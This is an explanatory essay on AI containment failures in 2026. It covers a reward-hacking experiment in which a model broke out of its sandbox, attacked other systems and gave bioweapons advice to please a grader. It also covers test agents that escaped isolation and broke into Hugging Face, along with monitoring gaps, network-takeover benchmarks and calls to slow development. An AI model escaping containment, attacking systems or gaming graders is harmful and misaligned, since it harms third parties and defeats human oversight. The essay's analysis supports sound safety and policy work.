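Anthropic has some evidence that faulty training can produce worse aims. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on making biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. The same model without this training misbehaved less. The experiment supports working on goals first, because better training made escapes less likely, but it also supports building containment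 first, because developers may not find every faulty task before training a model on it.

### Late because nobody started, or because nobody applied what was known?

Most of the protections that would have prevented these events already existed.

| Protection | Did it exist beforehand? | Was it working during the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning | Yes | No, OpenAI had not turned it on for these tests |
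| The safeguards in released products | Yes | No, the companies had removed them to measure full ability |
| A check that the test is offline | Yes | No, nobody had done it thoroughly |
| Separation between agents on different tasks | Yes, as a design requirement | No, the agents got around it |
| A sandbox with no unknown flaws | No | No |

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be a little optimistic, since the company had learned a lot about such attacks by then. It also found that the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems it runs on. The companies had a reason to test models without their usual safeguards, because they need to know what a model can do before they can choose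 suitable ones. But they could have used a monitor that only watches without spoiling the measurement.

Babcock and colleagues had already set six requirements for containment in 2016. OpenAI's container failed two of them, because it did not block unintended connections or keep separate tests from communicating. Clearing the agents' messages in July stopped the communication only briefly. The 2016 paper also called for several layers of protection, which Anthropic's tests largely lacked.

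Early work on containment fitted the AI of 2026 better than Ng or Hanson would have expected, at least as a list of what a container must do. The work had started in time, but the companies had not put enough of it into practice. This affects the estimate of lead time. If adoption is the slow part, another decade of design would have helped less than easy-to-use tools or a rule requiring developers to use them.

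The flaw in OpenAI's sandbox is the main exception, because no checklist would have revealed it. Finding such flaws in advance takes the long, expert review that Babcock and colleagues had in mind. AI may speed up that review. Anthropic now wants testers to have each model try to escape before the real test begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues proposed that human security researchers do that job.

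People who prefer to wait can also point to how quickly the companies responded. Anthropic had its hacking tests running again in 39 days, with new protections designed around real failures instead of imagined ones. That is roughly what Hanson and LeCun predicted. It worked because everyone was still able to make repairs after the first serious failures. But the problem was discovered only after it had affected other people's computers, and some of those people learned about it from Anthropic.

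### From the easiest network to the hardest

The UK AI Security Institute's tests give a rough idea of how long such repairs will remain effective. The institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take them over without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed.

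Models went from beating the small network to beating the hardest one in less than eight months. The result somewhat overstates what they could do to a real company, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, never beat the hardest network, so a sandbox that would have contained the models available in July may not contain those available in December.

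At this pace, repairs that take 39 days can keep up for now, but a container that takes six years to design and check cannot. Engineers could start the longer project and use quick repairs in the meantime, but they would have to design the container for models far more capable than today's, which brings back the problem of nearsightedness. Slowing the development of more capable models could also let containment keep pace.

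### Calls to slow down, and two deadlines

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down. His company had said on August 31 that the world would benefit if the industry adopted, as soon as possible, a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate its pace. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees had also signed a letter calling for more coordination.

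By Hanson's reasoning, the incidents should have been enough to make each company more careful, because whoever loses control of an AI bears much of the loss. They did become somewhat more careful, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work at their own expense. But Hugging Face and the other victims bore part of the loss, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. Both are reasons for a common rule. A slowdown would also give engineers more time before they need a stronger container, which helps only if they use the time to build one.

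The US government at first asked for something more modest. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, after Anthropic's October report, officials said AI companies must notify the people affected by such incidents and deal with the security problems. Prompt notice would have helped the Philadelphia police, but a company can't notify anyone about an incident it hasn't noticed.

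Six companies had also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before they have common standards to apply. They could begin by checking whether the tests each company believes are offline really are offline.
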